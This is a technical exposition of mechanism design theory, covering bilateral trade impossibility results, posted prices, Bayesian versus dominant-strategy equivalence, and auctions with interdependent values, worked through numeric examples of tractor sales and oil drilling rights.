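The mechanism is not ex-post incentive compatible. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80, the tractor's full value to the buyer, but could have bought it for about 0.50 by reporting a value just above 0.2.

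The mechanism also fails to make every trader willing to take part. A truthful buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 − 1/3, so a buyer with value 0 expects to lose 1/3, and any buyer with a value below about 0.82 would rather not participate. The seller gains too much, and a flat payment of 1/4 from the seller to the buyer would divide the gains evenly, leaving each with 1/12 on average. Both would then agree to take part before learning their types. But once they knew their types, a buyer with a value below 0.41 or a seller with a cost above 0.59 would still expect to lose.

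### Why no other payments would work

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no payments can solve this problem. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value b gets the tractor with probability b. Since buyers can imitate others with slightly different values, a buyer's average gain must rise with b at that rate, so a buyer with value b gains b²/2 more than a buyer with value 0. The average of this over all buyers is 1/6. Sellers must likewise gain 1/6 more on average than a seller with cost 1. If a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 are to break even, the two traders must together gain 1/3 on average, but trade produces only 1/6.

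An outsider would therefore have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the average shortfall under Vickrey payments. Relaxing dominant strategies to Bayesian incentive compatibility does not reduce the average subsidy. It only lets the outsider pay a fixed sum instead of one that varies between 0 and 1.

The theorem holds for any independent distributions with positive density over two overlapping intervals, but it can fail if the values have gaps. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, all equally likely. A price of 2 is efficient because only the seller with cost 1 and the buyer with value 3 should trade, and they are the only pair who both accept.

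Initial ownership also matters. Suppose two partners each own half of the tractor, and their values for the whole are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A partner with a value of 1/2 is now the hardest to satisfy, and does not know whether they will buy or sell. Giving the whole tractor to the partner who values it more creates an average gain of 1/6. Truthful reporting requires leaving the two partners, on average, a total of only 1/12 more than they would get if both had a value of 1/2. Because 1/12 is less than 1/6, efficient trade is possible without a subsidy.

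### The best balanced mechanism

When one person owns the whole tractor, the traders have to give up some trades. If a buyer with value b trades with a seller with cost s, all buyers with higher values, a share 1 − b of buyers, must gain more, or they would imitate that buyer. Sellers with costs below s, a share s of sellers, must also gain more for the same reason. The trade therefore produces a surplus of b − s but requires leaving (1 − b) + s to other buyers and sellers. The surplus covers this amount only if b − s is at least 1/2. Trades with larger gaps can subsidise those with smaller ones as long as the average gap among completed trades is at least 1/2, but under efficient trade the average is only 1/3.

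Trades with the smallest gaps between b and s produce the least gain and cost the most, so the best rule excludes them first. Trading only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4 raises the average gap among trades to exactly 1/2. The average gain is then 9/64 (about 0.141), which is 84% of the 1/6 that efficient trade would produce.

Traders can reach this result in a simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when b − s is at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, with these uniform values, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game produces a larger average gain without outside money.

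Nobody loses money in this equilibrium, and the budget always balances. But each trader has to guess the other's price. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.2, the buyer offers 0.617, the seller asks for 0.383 and the price is 0.50. A buyer who had known the seller's price could have matched it and saved almost 0.12.

### Posted prices

The traders can avoid this guesswork only if telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that essentially only posted prices meet this requirement. Someone fixes a price in advance, and the two trade if both accept it. The result also assumes that neither trader ever loses money and that the budget balances in every case.

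The proof is short for rules without lotteries. If there is no trade, no money can change hands, since whoever paid would lose. If there is a trade, the price cannot depend on either report, because the buyer would choose the report with the lowest price and the seller would choose the one with the highest.

If two buyer-seller pairs would each trade, the higher-value buyer would also trade with the lower-cost seller, and the price must be the same in all three trades. So every trade takes place at a single price p. Any buyer with a value above p and any seller with a cost below p must trade, because otherwise each could imitate a type who does.

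Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, removed the technical conditions in Hagerty and Rogerson's result and allowed for lotteries. Some truthful rules set a price that depends on the traders' reports but are still equivalent, on average, to a random posted price. For example, suppose the two trade with probability b − s when b is above s, at a price halfway between their reports. This rule gives each trader the same average gain, for every b and s, as drawing a price at random between 0 and 1 and letting each accept or refuse. The random price falls between s and b with probability b − s, and when it does, it averages (s + b)/2.

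With a posted price of p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p and the seller with probability p. When both accept, their combined gain averages 1/2, so the average gain over all cases is p(1 − p)/2. This peaks at 1/8 when p = 1/2. Drawing the price at random cannot improve on this, and a price uniform between 0 and 1 yields 1/12. Requiring dominant strategies and exact balance therefore lowers the average gain by 1/64 compared with the best Bayesian mechanism, about a ninth of that mechanism's gains.

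Čopič and Ponsatí show that no posted price is better than another for every pair of types. Whoever sets the price therefore needs some idea of how the traders' types are distributed, even though the traders need no beliefs about each other.

A rough idea of the traders' values and costs may be enough to set a good price. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that when the median cost is below the median value, a fixed price can secure at least half of the efficient gains. Any price between the two medians does this. The gain b − s is never more than the buyer's gain from buying at that price plus the seller's gain from selling at it, counting zero for anyone who would refuse. Each trader who accepts finds a willing partner at least half the time, so the traders keep at least half of this sum on average.

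Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, showed that when traders think only a limited number of steps ahead and the designer cannot observe how many, only random posted prices remain incentive compatible. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the posted-price result to several goods, for rules without lotteries.

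The result depends on the seller receiving exactly what the buyer pays. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) constructs a truthful mechanism that sometimes collects more from the buyer than it gives the seller, and sometimes lets trade occur only with a certain probability. This mechanism produces larger average gains than any posted price.

### A broker who balances the budget on average

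A broker who accepts some risk can do better still. Suppose the two trade when b exceeds s by at least 1/4, as in the split-the-difference game. The buyer now pays s + 1/4, the lowest value she could have reported and still bought the tractor. The seller receives b − 1/4, the highest value he could have reported and still sold it. Reporting truthfully is again a dominant strategy, and neither trader loses money, though the broker may.

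If b is 0.8 and s is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.45 and the seller receives 0.55, so the broker contributes 0.10. If b is 0.6 and s is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.55 and the seller receives 0.35, so the broker keeps 0.20. In general the broker keeps 1/2 − (b − s) from each trade, which ranges from a gain of 1/4 to a loss of 1/2. It averages zero because b − s averages 1/2 across trades.

| Rule | Average gain | Best to be truthful | Can a truthful trader lose money? | Budget |
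|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey payments | 1/6 | Always | No | Average shortfall of 1/6 |
| Expected-externality mechanism | 1/6 | On average | Yes | Balances in every case |
| Split-the-difference game, as a direct mechanism | 9/64 | On average | No | Balances in every case |
| Broker with a minimum gap of 1/4 | 9/64 | Always | No | Balances on average |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 1/8 | Always | No | Balances in every case |

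Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker makes the most profit by requiring a larger gap, of at least 1/2, and buying at b − 1/2 and selling at s + 1/2. The broker never loses money and earns 1/24 on average, but the total gain from trade falls to 1/12.

### What the equivalence theorems preserve

The broker's rule gives every type of trader the same average gain as the split-the-difference game. For example, a buyer with value 0.8 expects to gain about 0.151 under either. Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, proved that for any Bayesian mechanism in that model, some dominant-strategy mechanism gives each type the same average probability of trade and the same average payment.

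Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended the result to other collective decisions, including trade between a buyer and a seller. They assume that utilities are linear and that each person's type is a single number, private and independent of the others' types. The dominant-strategy counterpart preserves each type's average gain and the expected surplus from the original mechanism. If no one expects to lose by taking part in the original, no one ever loses money in the counterpart.

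These theorems are consistent with the posted-price result, even though a posted price yields only 1/8 and the best Bayesian mechanism yields 9/64, because they preserve only averages. Total payments have the same average as before but need not add up to zero in each case. In the counterpart of the split-the-difference game, the traders no longer have to guess, and the broker bears the risk that the payments do not match.

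The dominant-strategy counterpart may also have to change who gets the good. Gershkov and colleagues give an example with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high type. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 if their types match and 1/4 if they differ. Both types win 3/8 of the time on average, so the Bayesian condition can hold. But against a low-type rival, a bidder's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as their own type rises, which cannot happen in a dominant-strategy auction. The counterpart gives each bidder a 3/8 chance in every case, which leaves the averages unchanged. The general proof does the same by using the least uneven rule with the required averages.

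This smoothing often requires lotteries. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, studied two people choosing between two alternatives, such as trade and no trade. A Bayesian mechanism can match the payoffs of a dominant-strategy mechanism without lotteries only if the two produce the same outcome in every case. The split-the-difference game meets this condition because the broker's rule produces the same trades.

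### When the equivalence fails

The equivalence fails when types are correlated, as the entry fees in the last section showed. It can also fail when types are independent but a single number cannot describe each one. Gershkov and colleagues describe an auction in which two bidders compete for two identical units. Each bidder is equally likely to value the first and second units at 1 and 1, at 2 and 1, or at 5 and 3. The best Bayesian auction earns 191/45, or about 4.244, while the best dominant-strategy auction earns 38/9, or about 4.222.

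Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found exactly when the equivalence is guaranteed for a finite number of types and prizes. Write u(t, x) for the value of prize x to type t. Every Bayesian mechanism has a dominant-strategy counterpart, whatever the number of people, the available alternatives and the independent distributions of types, if and only if

u(t, x) = M(t) · f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

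The last two terms do not affect how types differ in their preferences between prizes, so all such differences must come from M(t), which multiplies a fixed score f(x) for each prize. The condition would hold if farmers differed only in how much land they had to plough, and a tractor's value to each farmer were acreage times power. It would fail if some farmers cared more about power and others more about fuel.

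The two-unit auction violates the condition because no single number can describe how bidders' values differ across the three types. Compared with a bidder of the first type, a bidder of the second type values only the first unit more, while a bidder of the third type values both units more.

With only two prizes, such as having the tractor or not, the condition always holds. It can fail only when there are at least three types and three prizes. For three of each, Whitmeyer constructs a Bayesian mechanism with an expected surplus of 2/3, while any dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each type the same average gain has a surplus of at most 5/9. With at least three types and three prizes, almost all utilities violate the condition. A violation means only that the equivalence fails in some setting with those utilities, so a particular auction may still have a counterpart.

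### Worst-case reasons to use dominant strategies

A seller may have a reason to choose a dominant-strategy auction even where the equivalence fails. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) respond to Robert Wilson's criticism that game theorists assume too much common knowledge. The seller in their model knows the distribution of values but not what bidders believe about one another, and judges each auction by its revenue under the worst possible beliefs. Under a regularity condition, no auction guarantees more revenue than the best dominant-strategy auction.

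The entry-fee example from the last section shows how the argument works. Two bidders each had a value of 1/2 or 1, and their values were equal with probability 2/3. The best dominant-strategy auction in which bidders never lost money earned 3/4 on average. Entry fees that exploited the bidders' beliefs raised this to 5/6.

Now suppose bidders with value 1/2 think the rival is equally likely to have either value, while bidders with value 1 believe what they did before. If the seller changes the charge for reporting 1/2, she can change the charge for reporting 1 by the same amount without giving anyone a reason to lie. She therefore collects the change from every bidder. Across all bidders, rivals of each value are equally common, so a bet that looks fair to a low-value bidder earns the seller nothing on average. Even a seller who knew bidders held these beliefs could earn at most 3/4, so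 no auction can guarantee more. The dominant-strategy auction earns 3/4 whatever the bidders believe.

Zhou (2025) generalises this result beyond single-item auctions. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019), a published comment on Chung and Ely, disputes their conclusion. A weakness of worst-case tests is that they ignore easy improvements in other cases. Suppose two bidders disagree about what a third will report. The seller could run the dominant-strategy auction and, for a small fee, let those two bet against each other on the third's report. Nobody's report affects their own bet, so truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy. The seller never earns less, and earns more whenever the two bet, but the worst-case guarantee is the same.

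Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, study a seller who does not know the distribution of values either. In their basic model, values lie between 0 and 1 and are independent draws from the same distribution, and the seller knows only the average of the highest value. They prove that the most revenue a dominant-strategy auction can guarantee equals what a seller who knows the distribution would earn from the best Bayesian auction for it when that distribution is the least favourable one. A dominant-strategy auction therefore gives the best guarantee available.

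Suppose there are two bidders and the highest value averages 0.5. A second-price auction without a reserve guarantees the seller revenue of only about 0.086. In its worst case, each bidder values the good at 1 with probability 0.29 and at 0 otherwise, so a high bidder usually has no competition. A fixed reserve of 0.5 can earn even less, about 0.01, if nearly all values are 0.49 and a few are 1, because the good rarely sells. The best auction draws the reserve at random from a particular distribution. It guarantees about 0.21, because values just below any one reserve reduce revenue only a little.

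If the seller instead knows the average of the second-highest value, the second-price auction without a reserve gives the best guarantee, because it earns exactly that average under every distribution. Bachrach and colleagues show that both results still hold if values may be correlated in a way the seller does not know.

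## An auction where each bidder holds part of the information about value

Oil companies bidding for drilling rights have to consider what a rival's bid reveals about the value of the tract, which bidders with private values never have to do. Suppose two firms want the right to drill a tract of seabed, and each has run its own test, which gives firm 1 a signal s and firm 2 a signal t. The signals are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The tract is worth s + t/2 to firm 1 and t + s/2 to firm 2. A firm's own signal counts for more because it also reflects the firm's own drilling costs.

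An auction can make truthful reporting the best choice for every pair of signals, but only if the other firm is truthful too.

### The winner's curse

Suppose firm 1's signal is 0.8. Firm 2's signal averages 0.5, so before the auction firm 1 expects the tract to be worth 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. But if the firm with the higher signal wins, firm 1 wins only when firm 2's signal is below 0.8. Firm 2's signal then averages 0.4, and the tract is worth 1.00 on average. A bidder who overlooks this drop in expected value and pays too much suffers the winner's curse.

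Winning lowers a firm's estimate of the tract's value by more when there are more rivals. With four rivals, and half of each one's signal added to the value, firm 1 would expect the tract to be worth 1.8 before the auction but only 1.6 if it won.

Suppose both firms overlook the problem in a second-price auction and bid what they expect the tract to be worth, which is their own signal plus 0.25. A firm with a signal of 0.2 bids 0.45. It wins only if its rival's signal t is below 0.2. It then pays t + 0.25 for a tract worth 0.2 + t/2, so it loses between 0.05 and 0.15.

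Avoiding the curse means bidding less for some signals and more for others. In a second-price auction, a small change in a firm's bid affects its profit only when the rival's bid is almost the same. Each firm should therefore bid what the tract would be worth if its rival's signal equalled its own, which is 1.5 times its signal. The firm with a signal of 0.2 should bid 0.30 instead of 0.45, but a firm with a signal of 0.8 should bid 1.20 instead of 1.05.

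### The generalised Vickrey auction

The generalised Vickrey auction turns this idea into a direct mechanism. Both firms report their signals, and the firm with the higher report wins. The winner pays what the tract would have been worth to it if its signal had been just high enough to win.

Suppose the signals are 0.8 and 0.4, and both firms report truthfully. Firm 1 wins a tract worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. It would have won with any report above 0.4, and at a signal of 0.4 the tract would have been worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. So firm 1 pays 0.6 and gains 0.4.

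The generalised Vickrey price depends only on the rival's report, so the winner cannot lower it by misreporting. This would not hold under a simpler rule in which the seller works out both firms' values from the reports and charges the winner the lower one. Here firm 1 would pay firm 2's value of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which depends partly on firm 1's own report. By reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8, firm 1 would still win and would pay only 0.65.

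The proof of ex-post incentive compatibility is short. Suppose firm 2 truthfully reports t. If firm 1 reports anything above t, it wins, pays 1.5t and gains

(s + t/2) − 1.5t = s − t.

If firm 1 reports anything below t, it pays nothing and gains nothing. It therefore wants to win when s is above t and lose when s is below t, and a truthful report does both. The same argument works for firm 2. The auction is also ex-post individually rational, since a truthful winner gains s − t and a loser pays nothing.

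Firm 1's gain of s − t is the same as it would get in a second-price auction with private values of s and t, because firm 2's signal adds t/2 to both the value of the tract and the price. A firm with a signal of 0.8 gains 0.32 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26, as in the private-value example.

The first-price auction has an equilibrium in which each firm bids three quarters of its signal. A firm with a signal of 0.8 bids 0.60, which is also the average price it would pay if it won the generalised Vickrey auction. Its average gain is again 0.32, and the standard deviation falls to 0.19. Unlike a first-price bidder with private values, the firm knows what it would pay if it won but not how much it would gain, because the tract could be worth anything from 0.8 to 1.2.

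### Truth under every belief

The first-price equilibrium depends on the firms' beliefs, as it did with private values. In the generalised Vickrey auction, reporting truthfully is best whatever the value of t, so beliefs about t make no difference.

This example illustrates Bergemann and Morris's proof that ex-post incentive compatibility is equivalent to truthfulness under every belief. "Every belief" includes beliefs about other people's beliefs, so firm 1 may be wrong about what firm 2 thinks of firm 1's test. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, use an auction with interdependent values as their main example.

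The seller can therefore run the generalised Vickrey auction without knowing how the signals are distributed, but must know how they determine values. If the seller wrongly thinks that only a quarter of the rival's signal counts, it will charge 1.25t. A firm with a signal of 0.7 facing a rival with 0.8 could then win by exaggerating its signal, and pay 1.0 for a tract worth 1.1.

### When a higher signal should win

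The proof relied on two facts. A higher signal makes the tract worth more to the firm that receives it, and a firm that should win with one signal should also win with a higher one. The single-crossing condition guarantees the second fact. It requires that, as one bidder's signal rises and the others stay fixed, the difference between that bidder's value and any rival's crosses zero at most once, and only from below. If β is the weight on the rival's signal, the difference between the firms' values is (1 − β)(s − t), so the condition holds for any β below 1.

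The Vickrey auction can fail if one firm's test result affects the other firm's value more than its own. Suppose only firm 1 has tested the tract, and its signal is s. The tract is worth s to firm 1 and 2s² to firm 2, whose equipment suits rich fields. Firm 1 values the tract more when s is below 0.5, and firm 2 does when s is above 0.5, so an efficient auction must let firm 1 win with a signal of 0.4 and lose with 0.6. Let c be the extra cost to firm 1 of winning compared with losing. Firm 1 will be truthful at 0.4 only if c is at most 0.4, and at 0.6 only if c is at least 0.6, so no c satisfies both conditions. *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* credits Eric Maskin with showing in 1992 that the Vickrey auction can fail in this way.

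A lottery can recover some of the lost surplus. Suppose the tract is worth 1 to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2 if firm 1's signal is low, and 1.01 to firm 1 and 100 to firm 2 if the signal is high. Firm 1's chance of winning cannot fall as its signal rises. If this chance is q at the low signal, the auction secures a fraction q of the efficient surplus at that signal and at most about 1 − q at the high signal. The seller can therefore guarantee at most about half, by tossing a coin. *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (2021) cites a general bound that, without single crossing, in some settings no ex-post truthful and voluntary auction can guarantee more than half of the efficient surplus, even with lotteries.

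### The same price from an ascending auction

The two firms can reach the generalised Vickrey price without reporting their signals. The price rises from zero, and each firm drops out when the price reaches 1.5 times its own signal. If firm 1's signal is 0.8 and firm 2's is 0.4, firm 2 drops out at 0.6 and firm 1 wins at that price.

To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose firm 2 drops out at a price of p. Firm 1 can infer that firm 2's signal is p/1.5, so the tract is worth s + p/3. This is more than p when p is below 1.5s and less than p when p is above 1.5s. Firm 1 is therefore glad to win at any price up to 1.5s and would regret winning at a higher one, whatever firm 2's signal is. The seller no longer needs to know the weight on the rival's signal, because the firms use it when they decide how long to stay.

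With two firms, sealed second-price bids of 1.5 times each signal give the same result, but with three firms the ascending auction protects the winner better. Suppose each firm's value is its own signal plus half of each rival's, and the signals are 0.42, 0.40 and 0. In the ascending auction, the third firm drops out immediately, which reveals its signal. The second firm then stays until the price reaches 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, and the first pays 0.60 for a tract worth 0.62.

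In the sealed auction, firms bid without learning the lowest signal, so they use its average. In equilibrium, each firm bids 1.75 times its signal. This is the sum of its own signal, half that amount for a rival it ties with, and a quarter for the third firm, whose signal is on average half of theirs. The second firm bids 0.70, so the first pays 0.70 for a tract worth 0.62. The winner loses 0.08 even though both firms bid correctly given what they knew.

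If the firms also differ in how signals affect their values, the wrong firm may win the sealed auction. According to *Ascending auctions*, the ascending auction of a single good still has an efficient ex-post equilibrium under mild assumptions, but the second-price auction would be inefficient with more than two bidders.

Similarly, for several identical goods, Ausubel finds in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* that the open auction in which Red and Blue each won an item may remain efficient when values are interdependent, but that the sealed Vickrey auction suffers from a generalised winner's curse. Perry and Reny (1999), in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, achieve efficiency with a different auction, which is strategically equivalent to a collection of two-bidder second-price auctions for one unit each.

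### A rival who misreports

Now suppose firm 2 misreports its signal of 0.4 as 0.7 in the generalised Vickrey auction. Firm 1 truthfully reports 0.8 and wins. The tract is still worth 1.0, but the price is now 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so firm 1 loses 0.05. It would have done better to report 0.6 and lose the auction.

This could not happen with private values, where the price never exceeded the winner's own report. Here the auctioneer uses firm 2's report to work out what the tract is worth to firm 1. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) gives this as the reason truthful reporting cannot be a dominant strategy in such auctions, and adds that bidders cannot safely participate either if signals are misreported.

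In general, if firm 2's true signal is t but it reports y, firm 1 gains s + t/2 − 1.5y by winning. It should therefore win only if

s + (t − y)/2 > y,

which it can ensure by reporting s + (t − y)/2. This equals s only if firm 2 is truthful. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, which loses to 0.7 as it should. If firm 2 understates its signal, firm 1 should exaggerate its own.

Firm 2 takes a risk by exaggerating. If firm 1's signal had been 0.5, firm 2 would have won and paid 0.75 for a tract worth 0.65. A firm that believes its rival is truthful therefore has no reason to lie. But a firm might still lie out of spite, by mistake, or because it expects its rival to lie.

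The ascending auction has the same weakness. If firm 2 stays in until the price reaches 1.05, firm 1 infers that firm 2's signal is 0.7 and is happy to win. It learns that it has overpaid only when it drills.

### Many equilibria

Two careful firms with correct expectations about each other may still not tell the truth. In *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019, first circulated in 2000), Chung and Ely show that the second-price auction with two bidders has infinitely many inefficient ex-post equilibria. We can build one for the oil tract.

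Suppose both firms bid 1.5 times their signals, except when their signals are between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, firm 1 bids aggressively and firm 2 bids cautiously:

firm 1 bids 0.6 + s/2, and firm 2 bids 0.4 + t/2.

If s is 0.45 and t is 0.55, firm 1 bids 0.825 and firm 2 bids 0.675. Firm 1 wins, although the tract is worth more to firm 2 (0.775) than to firm 1 (0.725).

Neither firm regrets its bid. When both signals are in the range, firm 1 pays 0.4 + t/2 for a tract worth s + t/2, so it gains s − 0.4, which is never negative. To win instead, firm 2 would have to pay 0.6 + s/2 for a tract worth t + s/2, so it would gain t − 0.6, which is never positive. If one of the signals is outside the range, the firm with the higher signal wins and neither firm wants to change its bid. Other ranges also work, so there are infinitely many such equilibria.

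An earlier example with private values also had an inefficient ex-post equilibrium, in which one bidder always bid 100 and everyone else bid 0. We could dismiss that equilibrium because its bids were dominated, but we cannot dismiss this one. Firm 1's bid of 0.825 is reasonable for a signal of 0.45, since the tract could be worth anything from 0.45 to 0.95 to the firm. Birulin (2003), in *Inefficient ex-post equilibria in efficient auctions*, finds a continuum of such equilibria in the ascending auction with two dissimilar bidders and extends the result to every auction that has an efficient ex-post equilibrium.

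These equilibria survive because firms are often indifferent between reports. A loser does equally well with any other losing report. Bergemann and Morris (2008), in *Ex post implementation*, show that a designer can rule out bad ex-post equilibria if single crossing holds and truth is strictly better than any lie when the others are truthful. The seller can make truth strictly better by occasionally replacing the contest with a lottery in which a higher report gives a firm a higher chance of winning, at a suitably higher charge. Any change in a firm's report then slightly changes its expected payoff, and firm 1's only best reply to a rival's known signal t and report y is s + (t − y)/2.

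In an ex-post equilibrium, firm 1's exaggeration must therefore equal minus half of firm 2's, and firm 2's must equal minus half of firm 1's. Both conditions can hold only if neither firm exaggerates. However, this argument covers only equilibria in which neither firm would change its report after learning the other's signal. There may still be bad Bayesian equilibria, in which each firm's report is best on average given its beliefs.

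### Reasoning towards the truth

We need a stronger argument to rule out bad equilibria under every belief. One approach is to eliminate bids that make no sense, then bids that make no sense once those are gone, and so on. This doesn't require firms to expect any particular equilibrium.

In the two-firm second-price auction, the efficient bid for a signal of 0.5 is 0.75. The tract is worth between s and s + 0.5 to a firm with a signal of s. A firm with a signal below 0.25 should therefore never bid as much as 0.75, and a firm with a signal above 0.75 should always bid more.

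If both firms know this, each can infer that a rival who bids 0.75 has a signal between 0.25 and 0.75. A firm that just beats such a rival gets a tract worth between s + 0.125 and s + 0.375. That rules out a bid of 0.75 for signals below 0.375 or above 0.625. Each round halves the range of signals, and in the end only a firm with a signal of 0.5 bids 0.75. The third round rules out the bid of 0.825 from a firm with a signal of 0.45. Every inefficient equilibrium is eventually ruled out, though those with a narrower range take more rounds.

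Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single crossing is enough for this process to lead to the efficient outcome. Single crossing is not enough when there are more bidders. Suppose each of I bidders has a value equal to their own signal plus γ times the sum of the others' signals. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, add a small lottery like the one above, so that a bidder who knows the others' signals and reports does best to report their own signal plus γ times the total amount by which the others have understated theirs.

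At first, each rival's report could be wrong by as much as 1, so a sensible bidder's report is within γ(I − 1) of the truth. If all rivals are sensible in this sense, the bidder's own report should be within (γ(I − 1))² of the truth, and after k rounds within

(γ(I − 1))ᵏ.

This shrinks to zero only if γ is less than 1/(I − 1), so a bidder's own signal must matter more to them than all the others' signals combined. Chung and Ely found the same limit in their model with three or more bidders. Single crossing requires only that γ be less than 1, however many bidders there are.

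The result removes strategic uncertainty only for bidders who trust one another to reason many steps ahead, because each round of the process requires a firm to be confident that its rivals have reasoned one step further. Bringing reports within 0.001 of the truth takes ten rounds with two firms and a weight of 1/2, and 31 rounds with three firms and a weight of 0.4. If two firms with a weight of 1/2 stop after two rounds, a report can still be wrong by 0.25, and a truthful winner can lose as much as 0.125.

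With three firms and a weight of 1/2, the process doesn't start. Suppose each firm is sure that both rivals' signals are 1 minus its own. A firm with a signal of 0.8 then thinks the tract is worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, and a firm with a signal of 0.3 thinks it is worth 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0. Each firm thinks the tract is worth 1.0 whatever its signal, so no auction can give firms with different signals a reason to act differently.

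Bergemann and Morris show that above the limit, more complicated mechanisms don't help, even if bidders can report more than their signals. Chung and Ely had left this question open. Bergemann and Morris eliminate only bids that are never a best reply, while Chung and Ely eliminate any bid that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Chung and Ely show by example that the revelation principle fails under their process, so an indirect mechanism can sometimes succeed where every direct one fails.

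The strength of the interdependence depends on why bidders' signals matter to their rivals. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, each of two bidders' values is the sum of a common part and a private part, and each bidder sees only that sum plus noise. If the parts and the noise all have the same variance, the rival's signal should count for a fifth as much as the bidder's own. If there is no private part and both signals are equally accurate, the rival's signal should count just as much as the bidder's own, which makes the weight 1. The elimination argument then fails even with two bidders, although the generalised Vickrey auction is still ex-post incentive compatible.

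Open bidding may help above the limit. Bergemann and Morris (2007), in *An Ascending Auction for Interdependent Values*, study an ascending version of an almost efficient generalised Vickrey auction. If the bidders know one another's types, reasoning backwards from the end of the auction leads to a single outcome, even when the sealed version has several. But this result assumes no uncertainty about types, so it doesn't show that an ascending auction can remove both kinds of uncertainty at once.

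### Removing both kinds of uncertainty

Feng and Wu's ex-post strategy-proofness removes both by definition. It applies the dominant-strategy inequality from the first section to interdependent values, so truth must be a bidder's best report even if rivals misreport their types.

Suppose each firm's signal is one of 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1, and its value is its own signal plus β times its rival's signal. For a fixed rival report y, let Δq be the increase in a firm's chance of winning when it reports s instead of s − 1/K, and let Δp be the increase in its payment.

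A firm with signal s must not want to report s − 1/K, whatever the rival's true signal t is:

Δq · (s + βt) ≥ Δp for every t.

A firm with signal s − 1/K must not want to report s:

Δp ≥ Δq · (s − 1/K + βt) for every t.

As with private values, adding the two inequalities for the same t shows that Δq cannot be negative. Under ex-post incentive compatibility, the rival's report would have told us t, and we could have stopped there. But now the rival may be lying, so t can be anything, and each inequality must hold in its hardest case. The first is hardest to meet when t = 0, and the second when t = 1. Together they require

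Δq · s ≥ Δq · (s − 1/K + β).

If Δq is positive, dividing by it gives β ≤ 1/K, or βK ≤ 1. So if βK is above 1, Δq must be zero for every pair of neighbouring signals. A firm's report then has no effect on its chance of winning.

For the oil tract, β is 1/2. If signals come in steps of 0.1, then K is 10 and βK is 5. Suppose a firm wins by reporting 0.8 and loses by reporting 0.7. With a signal of 0.8, it must be willing to pay the extra cost of winning even if its rival's signal is 0, so that cost can be at most 0.8. But with a signal of 0.7, it must be unwilling to pay the same cost even if its rival's signal is 1, so the cost must also be at least 1.2, and no price meets both conditions.

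The auction must treat a signal of 0 like 0.1, 0.1 like 0.2, and so on up to 0.8. It must therefore treat 0 and 0.8 alike, even though a firm with a signal of 0 values the tract at no more than 0.5 and a firm with a signal of 0.8 values it at 0.8 or more. Feng and Wu call signals linked in this way "entangled".

Even a posted price fails this test. With private values, a buyer facing a posted price always knows whether to accept. Here, a firm with a signal of 0.8 that can buy the tract for 0.9 should accept only if its rival's signal is above 0.2, and it doesn't know that signal.

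The seller can still use a firm's report to determine another firm's outcome, though not its own. For example, the seller could always give the tract to firm 1 and charge it half of firm 2's report. Firm 2 would have no reason to lie, and if it told the truth, firm 1 would never lose money. The average surplus would be 0.75, compared with about 0.83 in the generalised Vickrey auction, which is a modest loss of efficiency. But the seller would earn only 0.25 on average instead of about 0.50, and no other ex-post strategy-proof rule with ex-post participation earns more. If firm 1 must also be protected from losses when firm 2 lies, the seller cannot charge anything.

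These restrictions disappear when signals are coarse enough. Suppose the only possible signals are 0, 1/2 and 1, so that βK = 1, and ties go to firm 2. If firm 2 reports 1/2, firm 1 wins only by reporting 1. The seller then charges firm 1 the most the tract could be worth to it with a losing signal, which is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If firm 1's signal is 1, the tract is worth at least 1 to it, so it can't lose money even if firm 2 is lying. If firm 1's signal is 1/2, the tract is worth at most 1 to it, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

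Feng and Wu show that when no two bidders have equal values, an efficient auction can meet their requirement exactly when a stronger form of single crossing holds. Under this condition, a bidder who should win with one signal should also win with every higher signal and every signal entangled with it. In their example, β can therefore be at most 1/K, whereas ordinary single crossing allows values up to 1.

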